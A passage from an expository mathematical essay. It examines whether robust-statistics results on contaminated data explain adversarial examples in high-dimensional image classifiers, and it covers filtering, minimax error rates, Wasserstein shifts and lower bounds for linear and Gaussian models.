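The method called filtering relies on a side effect of bad data. To move the average by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the observations must lie δ/ε away in that direction on average. They then add at least

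ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the bad points move the average by 10, and the variance along the diagonal, where all coordinates increase together, jumps from 1 to about 900. The variance of each separate coordinate stays close to 1, which is why checking the coordinates one by one fails.

Filtering works as follows:

1. Discard the observations that are obviously too far away, and compute the average and the covariance matrix of the rest.
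2. Find the direction in which the data have the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and computers can find it quickly.
3. If that variance is close to 1, return the average, since no group of outliers can have moved it far.
4. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the observations that lie furthest out in that direction, and start again.

The algorithm removes some clean observations, but its removal rule ensures that it discards more bad points than good ones. It does not need to find every outlier. Bad points at distance 100 from the mean in random directions may be impossible to recognise, but their effects on the average largely cancel.

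The extra factor √log(1/ε) comes from an adversary who also deletes clean data. Removing the most extreme fraction ε of the clean observations in one direction lowers the variance in that direction by about ε log(1/ε). Bad points can then add that much variance without being detected. Setting δ²/ε equal to ε log(1/ε) gives δ = ε√log(1/ε), the largest shift that this test can miss.

### Data that are not normal

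Contamination does more damage when the distribution is not normal, because rare extreme values may be genuine. Suppose the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1. A quantity might always be 0, or it might be 0 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%. The variance is below 1 in both cases, and the means are 0 and 0.1. An adversary who can change 1% of the data can make the two cases look identical. If the adversary can change a fraction ε of the data, the rare value is 1/√ε and the means differ by √ε.

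Diakonikolas and Kane give the following rates, which are the best possible up to constant factors. The k-th central moment is the average k-th power of the deviation from the mean, and a bound on it must hold in every direction.

| What the statistician knows about the clean data | Order of the error | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.010 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
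| Bounded k-th central moment, variance 1 in every direction | ε^(1−1/k) | 0.032 for k = 4 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.100 for σ = 1 |

For the three kinds of data that need not be normal, filtering and related methods reach these rates in polynomial time. (The same methods tend to work on clean data with many natural extreme values. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, proved that any estimator that withstands an adversary also copes with such data.)

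None of the rates contains d, but σ can depend on d. Suppose that all the pixels in a picture share a brightness level that varies from picture to picture with standard deviation s. The pictures then have a standard deviation of s√d in the direction where all pixels brighten together, and the bound σ√ε becomes s√(dε). This ℓ2 error grows with the number of pixels because the spread of the clean pictures grows in proportion to √d. The error per pixel remains s√ε.

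### What efficient algorithms may be unable to do

If an adversary can change or delete observations in exactly normal data, filtering has an error of ε√log(1/ε), although an error of ε is possible in principle. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart found evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap. They studied statistical-query algorithms, which never look at individual observations. Such an algorithm submits a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ. Most standard methods, including filtering, fit this description. Roughly 1/τ² observations are enough to estimate such an average, so a smaller tolerance corresponds to a larger sample. The number of queries corresponds to running time.

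In their proof, they construct data that are non-normal along one secret direction and exactly normal in all the others. If the distribution along that direction matches the normal in its first m moments, an algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in some power of d or use queries so precise that answering them would require a sample of size d raised to a power proportional to m. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm of this type can improve on an error of ε√log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor.

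Here the last factor depends only on ε and is about 1.5 at 10% contamination and 2.1 at 1%. Dimension determines how much computation it takes to remove that factor. The gap disappears under Huber's weaker model, where polynomial-time algorithms reach the optimal √(d/n) + ε.

In some related problems, dimension has a larger effect on the sample size needed. To estimate a covariance matrix to a fixed accuracy in every direction despite contamination, a sample proportional to d is enough in principle, but known efficient methods need one proportional to d². For d = 3,072, that means millions of observations instead of thousands. The same authors gave statistical-query evidence that efficient methods can't avoid this gap either.

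Such evidence is weaker than a proof that covers all algorithms. A popular alternative is to check whether low-degree polynomials of the data can detect the hidden structure. According to *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026), this approach makes the wrong prediction for the task of finding a lower-dimensional subspace that contains many of the observations.

### Effective rank and high contamination

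Recent work replaces the number of coordinates with effective rank, a better measure of how much the data vary. The effective rank of a covariance matrix Σ is its trace, the total variance over all coordinates, divided by the largest variance in any direction. It is d when the variance is the same in all directions and can be as low as 1. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) establishes the optimal error for a normal mean in terms of effective rank. Suppose the variances in 3,072 perpendicular directions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. They add up to about 1.64 and the largest is 1, so the effective rank is also about 1.64. With 10,000 observations, the sampling error is about √(1.64/10,000) = 0.013, compared with 0.55 if every direction had a variance of 1. Even the sampling term may therefore depend little on the number of pixels.

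*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) extended this to data with any bounded moment of order 2 or higher. Its algorithms repeatedly reweight the observations, computing only one top eigenvector per step. If the covariance is known, or is the same in all directions, they achieve the optimal rate, and the user need not know which moments are bounded. For a general unknown covariance, they guarantee only an error of order √ε times the largest standard deviation in any direction, and there is computational evidence that efficient methods cannot easily do better. The guarantees require contamination below about one third.

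Peng and Neykov's formula covers all levels of contamination up to one half. For a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, the squared error is of the order of the larger of

d / (n(1−2ε)) and ε² log(e/(1−2ε)).

Dimension and contamination do interact here. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can cancel the information in an equal number of clean observations, which leaves a useful sample of n(1−2ε). At 49% contamination, 100,000 observations carry about as much information as 2,000 clean ones, so the sampling error is about seven times as large as with clean data. More data still removes this error. The other expression does not depend on d and grows slowly as ε approaches one half.

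A statistician who does not know ε can still estimate the mean at the optimal rate, but cannot easily tell how accurate the estimate is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, studied regions that contain the true mean with high probability whenever contamination is at most 5%. The smallest such region has a diameter of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

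With a million clean observations in 3,072 dimensions, 1/√log(n/d) is about 0.42, although the estimate is typically only about 0.055 from the mean. The region has to be this wide because clean data from one normal distribution can look like contaminated data from another. Dimension affects the width of the guaranteed region here, and the error of the estimate still follows √(d/n) + ε.

### Realizable contamination

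One recent model does have a contamination term that depends on dimension. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) introduced this model, called realizable contamination, to describe data that go missing selectively. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, give the example of people with depression, who are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires. In the model's simplest form, an adversary chooses a function r(x) with values between 0 and ε, and each observation x disappears with probability r(x). The adversary can only hide observations, not alter or invent them.

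The adversary keeps at least a fraction 1−ε of the observations at every value, so the density of the remaining data can't be too far from the original anywhere. Because of this restriction, the statistician can reduce the error to zero with enough data, even when ε is above one half. Two normal distributions with slightly different means have nearly the same density near the centre, where selective hiding can make up the difference. Far out in the tails, the ratio between the densities is too large to hide, so the statistician has to rely on the tails, where observations are rare.

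Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, proved that the error is at least of order

log(1/(1−ε)) / √log(1 + ε²n/((1−ε)d)),

and that an estimator with unlimited computing time can match this. At ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, the expression is about 0.043 for d = 30 and 0.085 for d = 3,072. Increasing the sample a thousandfold lowers the second figure only to 0.037. Reaching a small error ρ takes about d·e^(1/ρ²) observations for a fixed ε, and about d^(1/ρ²) with the efficient methods that they analysed.

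Sources differ on the role of d in this model. According to Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, the sample size required in the 2024 paper is the sum of a term proportional to d and an exponential term. Dimension would then matter only for ordinary sampling error. Verchand and colleagues prove a lower bound in which d multiplies the exponential, which conflicts with the sum when d is large. The multiplied form has better support because it is proved for this model, and because the slow but accurate algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas describe also needs d times an exponential number of observations.

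Even so, this dependence on dimension gives little support to link 1. Hiding data is a special case of Huber contamination, so the rate √(d/n) + ε remains achievable. Dimension affects only how quickly the error falls below ε as the sample grows, and under general Huber contamination the error never falls below ε. A small change to the model also removes this effect. In mean-shift contamination, a fraction ε of the observations have the wrong mean but the usual normal variation around it. Verchand and colleagues report that the required sample size is then roughly d/ρ² plus an exponential term that does not depend on d.

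Realizable contamination is also not much like an attack on images. It would describe a set of training photographs in which blurred or dark pictures are more likely to be missing, but all the remaining pictures are unaltered. An attacker with a perturbation budget removes no pictures and may alter every test image.

Link 1 is therefore false as a general claim. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, the unavoidable error from a fixed fraction of bad data is about the same in 3,072 dimensions as in one. When the error does grow with dimension, the cause is usually an estimator that ignores how the coordinates vary together, a sample that is too small, or a special model such as selective hiding.

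## Corrupted training data and altered test images

Under Huber contamination, where a contaminator corrupts a few training points, unavoidable error does not grow with dimension. It might grow when an attacker alters every image slightly, and the proposed explanation can hold only if it does. The explanation then depends on links 2 and 3, which treat a classifier as an estimate made from data and an altered test image as a kind of contamination.

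### A few large changes or many small ones

Huber contamination limits how many points change, while a perturbation budget limits how far each point moves. Two distances between distributions measure these two kinds of change. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the smallest share of the probability that has to move to turn P into Q, no matter how far it moves. The W∞ distance is the smallest r for which P can be turned into Q without moving any probability further than r.

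One way to corrupt a large collection of images, whose values all lie on the usual 255-step scale from 0 to 1, is to shift every value by half a step, or about 0.002 (down if the value is already 1, otherwise up). Another is to move one image in every 1,000 a huge distance M away from the rest and leave the others unchanged.

| Distance, using the ℓ∞ norm | What it measures | Every value shifts by half a step | One image in 1,000 moves very far |
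|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The share of images that must move | 1 | 0.001 |
| W∞ | The longest move | 0.002 | About M |

The half-step shift is invisible, but none of the shifted images could have occurred before the shift, so the total variation distance is 1, its highest possible value. The distant image hardly affects total variation, but some probability has to move a distance of about M to reach it. Values in an image file can't exceed 1, which limits M to 1, but that is still about 32 times the budget of 8/255. These examples show that neither kind of small neighbourhood contains the other.

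For smooth distributions, the effect of a small shift on total variation distance depends on the dimension. If every coordinate of a normal distribution with variance 1 shifts by 0.0314, the W∞ distance in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.0314 in any dimension. The total variation distance is about 1.3% in one dimension, 62% in 3,072 dimensions and almost 100% in 150,528, the input dimension of a 224×224 colour image. In 3,072 dimensions, someone contaminating the data would have to replace most of it to imitate a shift that is barely noticeable in any one coordinate.

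Robust statisticians also considered small changes to all the data, which rounding routinely causes. Hampel in 1971, and Huber in a later textbook, used the Prokhorov metric, which covers both these changes and large changes to a small share of the data. The Prokhorov distance between two distributions is the smallest r for which one can be turned into the other by moving at most a share r of the probability further than r. By this measure, replacing 3% of the images and altering every pixel value by up to 0.03 are corruptions of about the same size. Link 3 is right in this broad sense. However, the lower bounds behind the chain concern rare gross errors, so they do not show how much harm small changes can do.

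*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* shows how differently the two budgets act. This 2025 paper sets separate limits on the share ε that may move anywhere and the distance r that everything else may move. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose a threshold that, say, 90% of future error scores will stay below. As *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains, protection against both kinds of corruption takes two adjustments. The user raises the 90% level by ε, and then adds the largest change in the score that a move of length r can cause. If ε is 5%, the level becomes 95% in any dimension. The other adjustment depends on how steeply the score responds to small changes in the image, which contamination theory does not limit. (*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) extends the guarantee so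 that it holds with high probability for the particular held-out sample in use.)

### Estimating a mean when every observation moves

Statisticians have also studied estimation from data in which every point has moved a little. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, measured such corruption by the W₁ distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the points move by ρ on average, their mean moves by at most ρ, so Zhu and colleagues call mean estimation trivial in this setting. Variance is harder to estimate, because an adversary who moves one point in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000 shifts the points by only 0.1 on average but can add 100 to the variance. If no point can move more than 0.1, as with a limit of 0.1 on the W∞ distance, the standard deviation in any direction can rise by at most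 0.1.

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, found the exact minimax error for estimating a mean under small shifts. One of their motivating examples is a program that classifies tissue samples as normal or cancerous, where differences in imaging technique between hospitals affect every picture. They limit the root-mean-square distance that observations move to ρ. If each coordinate has variance σ² and the adversary can coordinate the changes across the whole sample, the smallest worst-case value of the expected squared error is

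(ρ + σ√(d/n))².

The ordinary average achieves this for every value of ρ, although under Huber contamination a single outlier can make its error arbitrarily large. With a million observations in 3,072 dimensions, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the typical error is 0.1 + 0.055 = 0.155. The worst adversary finds the direction in which the sample average is already wrong and shifts every observation further that way. An adversary who must add the same fixed shift to every observation causes a typical error of about 0.114.

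Liu and Loh (2021) proved in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* that, for normal data and small ρ under the W₁ limit, the best achievable error is on the order of max(√(d/n), ρ). This closely resembles the rate √(d/n) + ε for Huber contamination, but ρ is a distance and ε is a fraction of the data.

A real data set may contain both gross errors and small shifts, and this combination defeats the simplest remedies. The average fails because of the outliers. Filtering relies on the good data having a limited variance, which shifts that are small only on average can inflate. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, nevertheless proved that filtering and related methods still work after a change to one parameter. Even when the shifts inflate the variance of the whole data set, a large and well-behaved subset survives,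 and these methods need no more than that. For data with equal variance in every direction and tails no heavier than normal, the error is of order

ε√log(1/ε) + ρ + √(d/n).

The small shifts add only a term of order ρ to the error, which no method can avoid because the adversary can move all points by ρ in the same direction. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, who had studied a weaker form of this mixed corruption, conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm could reach the optimal error for such data. Pittas and Pensia's result refutes this.

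In their model, ρ limits the average movement along each direction, whereas Nietert and colleagues limit the average Euclidean length of the moves. The two limits can differ by a factor of √d. If the adversary adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of 3,072 coordinates, each point moves about 5.5 in Euclidean length, but the average movement along any one direction is only about 0.08. The directional average is so much smaller because the noise points a different way for each observation.

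The factor √d is unavoidable when the adversary's limit applies to each coordinate and the changes all point in the same direction. Suppose two normal distributions differ only in their means, by 2δ in every coordinate. An adversary who can change each coordinate by δ can shift one distribution up and the other down until they coincide. Every estimator then has an ℓ2 error of at least δ√d in one of the two cases, by the two-point argument. Link 1 is therefore true if we replace Huber contamination with small changes to every coordinate and measure error in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the unavoidable error is only δ.

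### Who moves first

This repaired version of link 1 still concerns corrupted training data. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two settings by who moves first. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data before the statistician acts, whereas in distributionally robust optimisation, which covers attacks on a finished classifier, the statistician commits to a decision and the adversary then changes the conditions in which it is applied.

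Blanchet and colleagues show that the order calls for opposite strategies. Let θ be the quantity to choose, such as an estimate or a classifier's parameters, and let the loss measure how badly θ fits the data. A statistician with corrupted data can search for a plausible clean version:

choose θ to minimise [the smallest average loss over all plausible clean versions Q of the data].

This is a min-min problem, and an optimistic one, because the statistician may pick the version of the data that fits best. Against a later attack, the statistician has to prepare for the worst:

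choose θ to minimise [the largest average loss over all distributions Q that the adversary could produce].

This is a min-max problem. Adversarial training is an attempt to solve it for images, with a set of Q in which each training image moves by at most the perturbation budget.

The data on sleep, with 46 typed in place of 4.6, illustrate the difference. Suppose the loss is squared error and the min-min statistician may discard one observation. Discarding 46 reduces the loss most, and the average of the other nine is 1.24. The min-max statistician instead expects every future value to differ from a recorded one by up to 0.25, in whichever direction hurts more. Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*, worked out the loss in this case. With a shift of up to r, it is the average of

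(|x − θ| + r)².

For the sleep data, the best θ is 5.52, hardly better than the ordinary average of 5.72. Preparing for small future changes offers little protection against a gross error in the existing data, because the statistician treats the value 46 as genuine.

With d coordinates and an ℓ∞ budget r, this worst-case loss is a sum over coordinates and includes a term r²d. But the loss without an attack also grows in proportion to d. For normal data with variance 1 and r = 8/255, the attack raises the smallest achievable loss by about 5% in any dimension. So a term that grows with d doesn't by itself show that the problem gets relatively worse as d grows.

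An attacker who alters test images has the advantage of acting after the classifier is trained. They can inspect the classifier and choose the most damaging change to a given image, and the learner has no corrupted sample from which to work out what the attacker is doing. Someone who corrupts the training data must act without knowing what the statistician will do, and leaves evidence in the sample that filtering exploits.

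### How much contamination can raise a classifier's error

If an altered test image were contamination in Huber's sense, its effect would be easy to bound. Let A be the event that a classifier labels an image wrongly. Its error rate is P(A) under the original distribution P and Q(A) under a test distribution Q. If the total variation distance between P and Q is at most ε, then by definition

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + ε.

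Contaminating 5% of the test images therefore cannot lower a classifier's accuracy from 95% to below 90%, whatever the input dimension. If an attacker instead alters images within a perturbation budget and accuracy falls from 95% to 55%, the total variation distance between the original and altered image distributions must be at least 0.40.

Under the bound, a large total variation distance permits a large loss of accuracy but does not cause one. Vepakomma gives the example of photographs of dogs in a forest and photographs of dogs on roads, which are far apart in total variation. Yet classifiers' accuracies on different test sets often follow a simple linear relationship.

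Contaminated training data also have a limited effect on ordinary error. A classifier is indeed an estimate made from data, as link 2 has it, but what matters is how often its labels are wrong, not how far its parameters are from some ideal. Suppose the learner sees a distribution P̃ within total variation distance ε of P, and picks the classifier ĥ from some family that makes the fewest errors on P̃. Let h be the best classifier in the family for P. Then

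error of ĥ on P ≤ error of ĥ on P̃ + ε ≤ error of h on P̃ + ε ≤ error of h on P + 2ε.

The outer steps use the bound above, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest error on P̃. With 5% contamination, the error of ĥ is at most 10 percentage points above that of the best classifier in the family. Awasthi and colleagues extend this argument to contamination of both training and test data. If 5% of the test distribution is also corrupted, the excess error is at most 15 points.

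These bounds assume unlimited data and a learner that can find the classifier with the fewest errors. Under these assumptions, contaminating a few per cent of the training data cannot make a classifier fail on almost every image, however many dimensions the data has.

### Clean data and known distributions

One test of the proposed explanation is to train on clean data, so that ε = 0 and the contamination term disappears. Szegedy and colleagues trained their networks on standard data sets that no adversary had tampered with, and still found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. Even if labelling mistakes in such data sets keep ε above zero, an explanation based on contamination would have to show why a small ε makes nearly every image vulnerable. Correcting the training labels also would not stop an attacker from altering test images.

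Clean data leave the sampling error √(d/n), so the other test is to assume that the learner knows the true distributions exactly and has nothing to estimate. Awasthi and colleagues analyse a case in which the inputs are normal with variance 1 and the true label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. A learner who knows the weights makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 8/255 can reverse the sign of the sum for about 92% of inputs if there are 3,072 weights of equal size, and for 2.5% if only one coordinate has a nonzero weight.

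Every successful attack here moves the input across the true boundary, so it counts as a success only when judged by the original input's true label. The result still shows that knowing the distribution does not remove the problem under the usual definition of robust accuracy.

A smaller example avoids the true boundary and needs only two dimensions. Suppose each picture contains a faint signal, which is +0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every lorry, and a strong signal, which is +1 for cats and −1 for lorries in 95% of pictures, with the signs reversed in the rest. A learner who knows this can classify every picture correctly by following the faint signal. But an attacker who may change each signal by up to 0.03 can reverse the faint signal in every picture, which reduces that classifier's robust accuracy to zero. A classifier that follows the strong signal is right 95% of the time, with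 or without the attack.

The learner in this example is vulnerable because it minimises ordinary error, and the most accurate rule uses a signal that the attacker can easily change. A robust rule exists, but its ordinary accuracy is five percentage points lower. The example involves no contamination, estimation error or high dimension.

### From test-time robustness to training-time robustness

The best link between the two fields goes from test-time attacks to training-time corruption. Awasthi and colleagues start with the true distribution P and any distance metric between distributions. A classifier's robust loss at radius δ is its highest error rate on any distribution within δ of P. If the metric is W∞ with labels held fixed, this is the usual error under attack, because an adversary who can move every image by up to δ will choose the worst change for each one. Let η(δ) be the lowest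 robust loss that any classifier in a given family achieves at radius δ.

The learner does not see P. It sees a corrupted training distribution P̃ within δ₁ of P, and wants a classifier that withstands test-time changes of size δ₂. Their proposed method picks the classifier ĥ with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions within δ₁ + δ₂ of P̃. Claim 3 in their paper states that

robust loss of ĥ at radius δ₂ ≤ η(2δ₁ + δ₂).

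The proof uses the triangle inequality twice:

1. Any test distribution within δ₂ of P is within δ₁ + δ₂ of P̃. The learner has therefore prepared for every distribution that the attacker can produce, and the robust loss of ĥ is at most its worst-case error around P̃.
2. No classifier in the family has a lower worst-case error around P̃ than ĥ. In particular, ĥ does at least as well there as the classifier h that achieves η(2δ₁ + δ₂).
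3. Any distribution within δ₁ + δ₂ of P̃ is within 2δ₁ + δ₂ of P. The worst-case error of h around P̃ is therefore at most η(2δ₁ + δ₂).

Suppose some classifier in the family has an error rate of at most 10% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 12/255. Then even if an adversary alters the training images by up to 4/255, the learner can find a classifier whose error is at most 10% under test-time changes of up to 4/255. If the test images are unaltered, the learner can withstand training corruption of up to δ₁ whenever some classifier in the family withstands test-time changes of up to 2δ₁. Linear classifiers with a wide margin, meaning a wide gap between the boundary and the nearest examples, illustrate why. The gap is too wide for small changes to push a test image across it or for small changes to the training images to close it.

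Awasthi and colleagues do not expect the converse to hold in general. Training-time robustness means only that corrupted training data do little harm to accuracy on clean test images. In the example with two signals, a learner that ignores its training data and always follows the faint signal is unaffected by training corruption and has perfect accuracy on clean images, but an attacker can still fool it every time by altering the test image.

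Claim 3 also needs the same metric at both stages, because the triangle inequality can't combine a share of the data with a distance between images. Under total variation, the claim doesn't cover small changes to every image. Awasthi and colleagues had to handle the two kinds of corruption separately when they occurred together. For linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, they designed a polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates small shifts in both training and test data. If the training shifts are small enough relative to the test shifts, its robust loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, plus an error that shrinks with more data. The algorithm considers only classifiers whose weights have a small total size, which limits the combined effect of many small changes. When the training data also contain gross errors, the algorithm needs an extra step to remove outliers.

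The contrapositive of Claim 3 suggests a sound replacement for the four-link chain. Suppose someone proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below 20% on clean images when an adversary shifts the training images by up to r. Then, for some distribution in the class under study, every classifier in the family would have a robust loss of at least 20% at radius 2r. A lower bound on learning from corrupted data would imply vulnerability to adversarial examples, but the corruption would have to consist of small shifts.

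A one-dimensional example shows what such a bound requires. In one world all cats are at 0 and all lorries are at 2r, in equal numbers, and in another their positions are swapped. An adversary who moves every training point to r makes the two worlds look identical, so any learner has an error rate of at least 50% in one of them. In both worlds, a test-time attacker with a budget of 2r can move a cat to where the lorries are, so no classifier can have a robust loss below 50%. Both failures occur because the classes are only 2r apart, and Huber's lower bounds contain no information about the distance between classes.

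## When small changes to every pixel add up

Link 4 holds that in high dimension, small changes to each pixel must win. For a linear classifier, one can work out exactly when this happens. The score is the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d,

and the classifier answers "cat" if it is positive and "lorry" if it is negative. To attack a cat with a budget of δ per value, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. The score then falls by

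δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = δ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* bases its explanation on this sum. If the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by δmd, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than δ. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by only δ‖w‖₂. For 3,072 weights of equal size, that is 55 times less, which fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that networks can still recognize digits under heavy random noise. So training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on digits with random changes of ±0.25 reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on attacked digits reduced it to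 17.9%.

The same paper tested logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on handwritten 3s and 7s. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### The score can grow too

To bring a score to zero, the attacker needs a budget of

|w·x| / ‖w‖₁.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes high dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples, since small changes are enough to alter the predicted label when the score is small relative to the weights. This argument accounts only for growth in the combined size of the weights as pixels are added, but the score grows too if the extra pixels provide evidence about the label.

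Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made this objection and tested it. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplied the dimension by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required changes with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the dimension gives 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger images were hardly any easier to attack.

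They also constructed a task with 10,000-pixel pictures and no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and add up the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which takes a change of 0.5 in every pixel there, however many pixels the picture has.

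### Two normal classes

These examples show that a linear classifier can be robust in high dimension, but not how well the best possible classifier can do on a given task. For two normal distributions, we can calculate this exactly. Suppose cats and lorries are equally common, images of cats have mean θ, images of lorries have mean −θ, and every pixel has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The signal in pixel j is θⱼ. Without an attack, the best classifier has an error rate of Φ(−‖θ‖₂/σ), where Φ is again the standard normal probability.

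An attacker can shift all cats by −z and all lorries by +z, provided that no entry of z exceeds δ in size. The classes are still normal, but their means are now ±(θ − z), so no classifier can have an error rate below Φ(−‖θ − z‖₂/σ). The attacker wants θ − z to be as short as possible and therefore moves each signal towards zero by δ, or all the way to zero if it is smaller than that. The remaining signal in pixel j has size

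|sⱼ| = max(|θⱼ| − δ, 0)

and the same sign as θⱼ. Every classifier's robust error is therefore at least Φ(−‖s‖₂/σ).

A linear classifier with weights s achieves this. For a cat, its average score is s·θ, and the worst attack lowers the score by δ‖s‖₁. What remains is

s·θ − δ‖s‖₁ = Σ |sⱼ|(|θⱼ| − δ) = Σ sⱼ² = ‖s‖₂².

The noise gives the score a standard deviation of σ‖s‖₂, so the error rate is Φ(−‖s‖₂²/(σ‖s‖₂)) = Φ(−‖s‖₂/σ), which equals the lower bound. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a more general version that covers noise with any covariance and other kinds of budget.

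With δ = 8/255 and σ = 0.25, the formula gives very different results depending on how the signal changes with dimension:

| Signal | Pixels | Signal per pixel | Lowest clean error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length ‖θ‖₂ of 0.75 | 100 | 0.075 | 0.13% | 4% |
| Total length ‖θ‖₂ of 0.75 | 3,072 | 0.0135 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 0.05 in every pixel | 784 | 0.05 | Below 0.001% | 1.8% |
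| 0.05 in every pixel | 3,072 | 0.05 | Below 0.001% | 0.002% |

The first two rows divide a fixed total signal equally among the pixels. The length that survives the attack is 0.75 − δ√d, which reaches zero at about 570 pixels. Beyond that, the attacker can erase the signal completely, and no classifier does better than a coin toss. Link 4 is correct in this case. In the last two rows, each extra pixel adds a signal of 0.05, of which the attacker can erase only 0.031. The surviving length grows in proportion to √d, so higher dimension helps the classifier.

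So more pixels help if each adds a signal larger than the budget δ, but hurt if they divide a fixed signal, because each pixel's share then shrinks relative to δ.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget β gains nothing from extra pixels when ‖θ‖₂ is fixed. The attacker can shorten θ by at most β, so the lowest robust error is Φ(−(‖θ‖₂ − β)/σ) for β up to ‖θ‖₂. With ‖θ‖₂ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, this error is 16% whether the image has one pixel or 3,072. The √d in the first case comes only from the fixed limit per pixel.

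### What the best ordinary classifier loses

As in the earlier example with a faint and a strong signal, the classifier that is best without an attack can be needlessly fragile. Suppose 300 pixels have a signal of 0.08 and the other 2,772 have a signal of 0.02. Without an attack, the best classifier uses every pixel, with weights proportional to θ. Its error rate is 11% under an attack with δ = 8/255. The best robust classifier ignores the weak pixels. Its error rate is 0.04% under the same attack, and its accuracy without an attack is still almost perfect.

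The quantity δ‖w‖₁ measures the damage to a classifier with particular weights w. A large value shows that this classifier is fragile, but another might still be robust. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the difference between the two classifiers to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the noise. When the norm and the noise match, as with an ℓ2 budget and equal independent noise in every pixel, the same classifier is best at every budget.

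### When pixels are not independent

The fall in error from 1.8% to 0.002% depends on independent noise, which averages out over many pixels. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Suppose every pixel still has a signal of 0.05 and noise of 0.25, but the noise in any two pixels has a correlation of 0.1. The lowest clean error is then about 26% and the lowest robust error about 41%, at both 784 and 3,072 pixels. Adding pixels lowers these errors by almost nothing, because the shared part of the noise doesn't average out.

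An extreme case is a picture enlarged by copying each pixel several times. The classifier can average the copies, and the attacker can move that average by at most δ, so the enlargement doesn't help the attacker. It doesn't hurt them either, because they can change all the copies together. The lowest robust error is therefore the same at every size.

### From two images to a matching problem

The attacker's strategy of making classes overlap works for any two classes, including real ones, which are not normally distributed. Two images from different classes form a conflicting pair if the attacker can turn both into the same picture. In the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, this is possible if the images are at most twice the attacker's budget apart, since the attacker can move both to the midpoint. A classifier has to give that picture one label, so it gets at most one of the pair right. This is the test-time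 counterpart of the two-point bound, with two images in place of two possible means.

If a set of 100 cat images and 100 lorry images contains 12 conflicting pairs, with no image in more than one pair, then every classifier makes at least 12 errors in 200 under attack, or 6%. The pairs have to be separate because one odd-looking lorry might conflict with 50 cats, and a classifier could mislabel only that lorry and still get all 50 cats right. The largest possible number of separate pairs therefore gives the best lower bound of this kind. A theorem on matchings by König and Egerváry implies that some classifier achieves this bound.

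Bhagoji and colleagues proved the equivalent statement for general distributions. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest robust error of any classifier is

(1 − C)/2,

where C is the smallest share of one class that remains unmatched when each cat may be matched only to a lorry within two budgets. In the example, C is 0.88 and the formula gives 6%. With a budget of zero, C is the total variation distance between the classes. The bound applies even to tasks that a classifier can solve perfectly when there is no attack, since it depends only on the distances between images of different classes.

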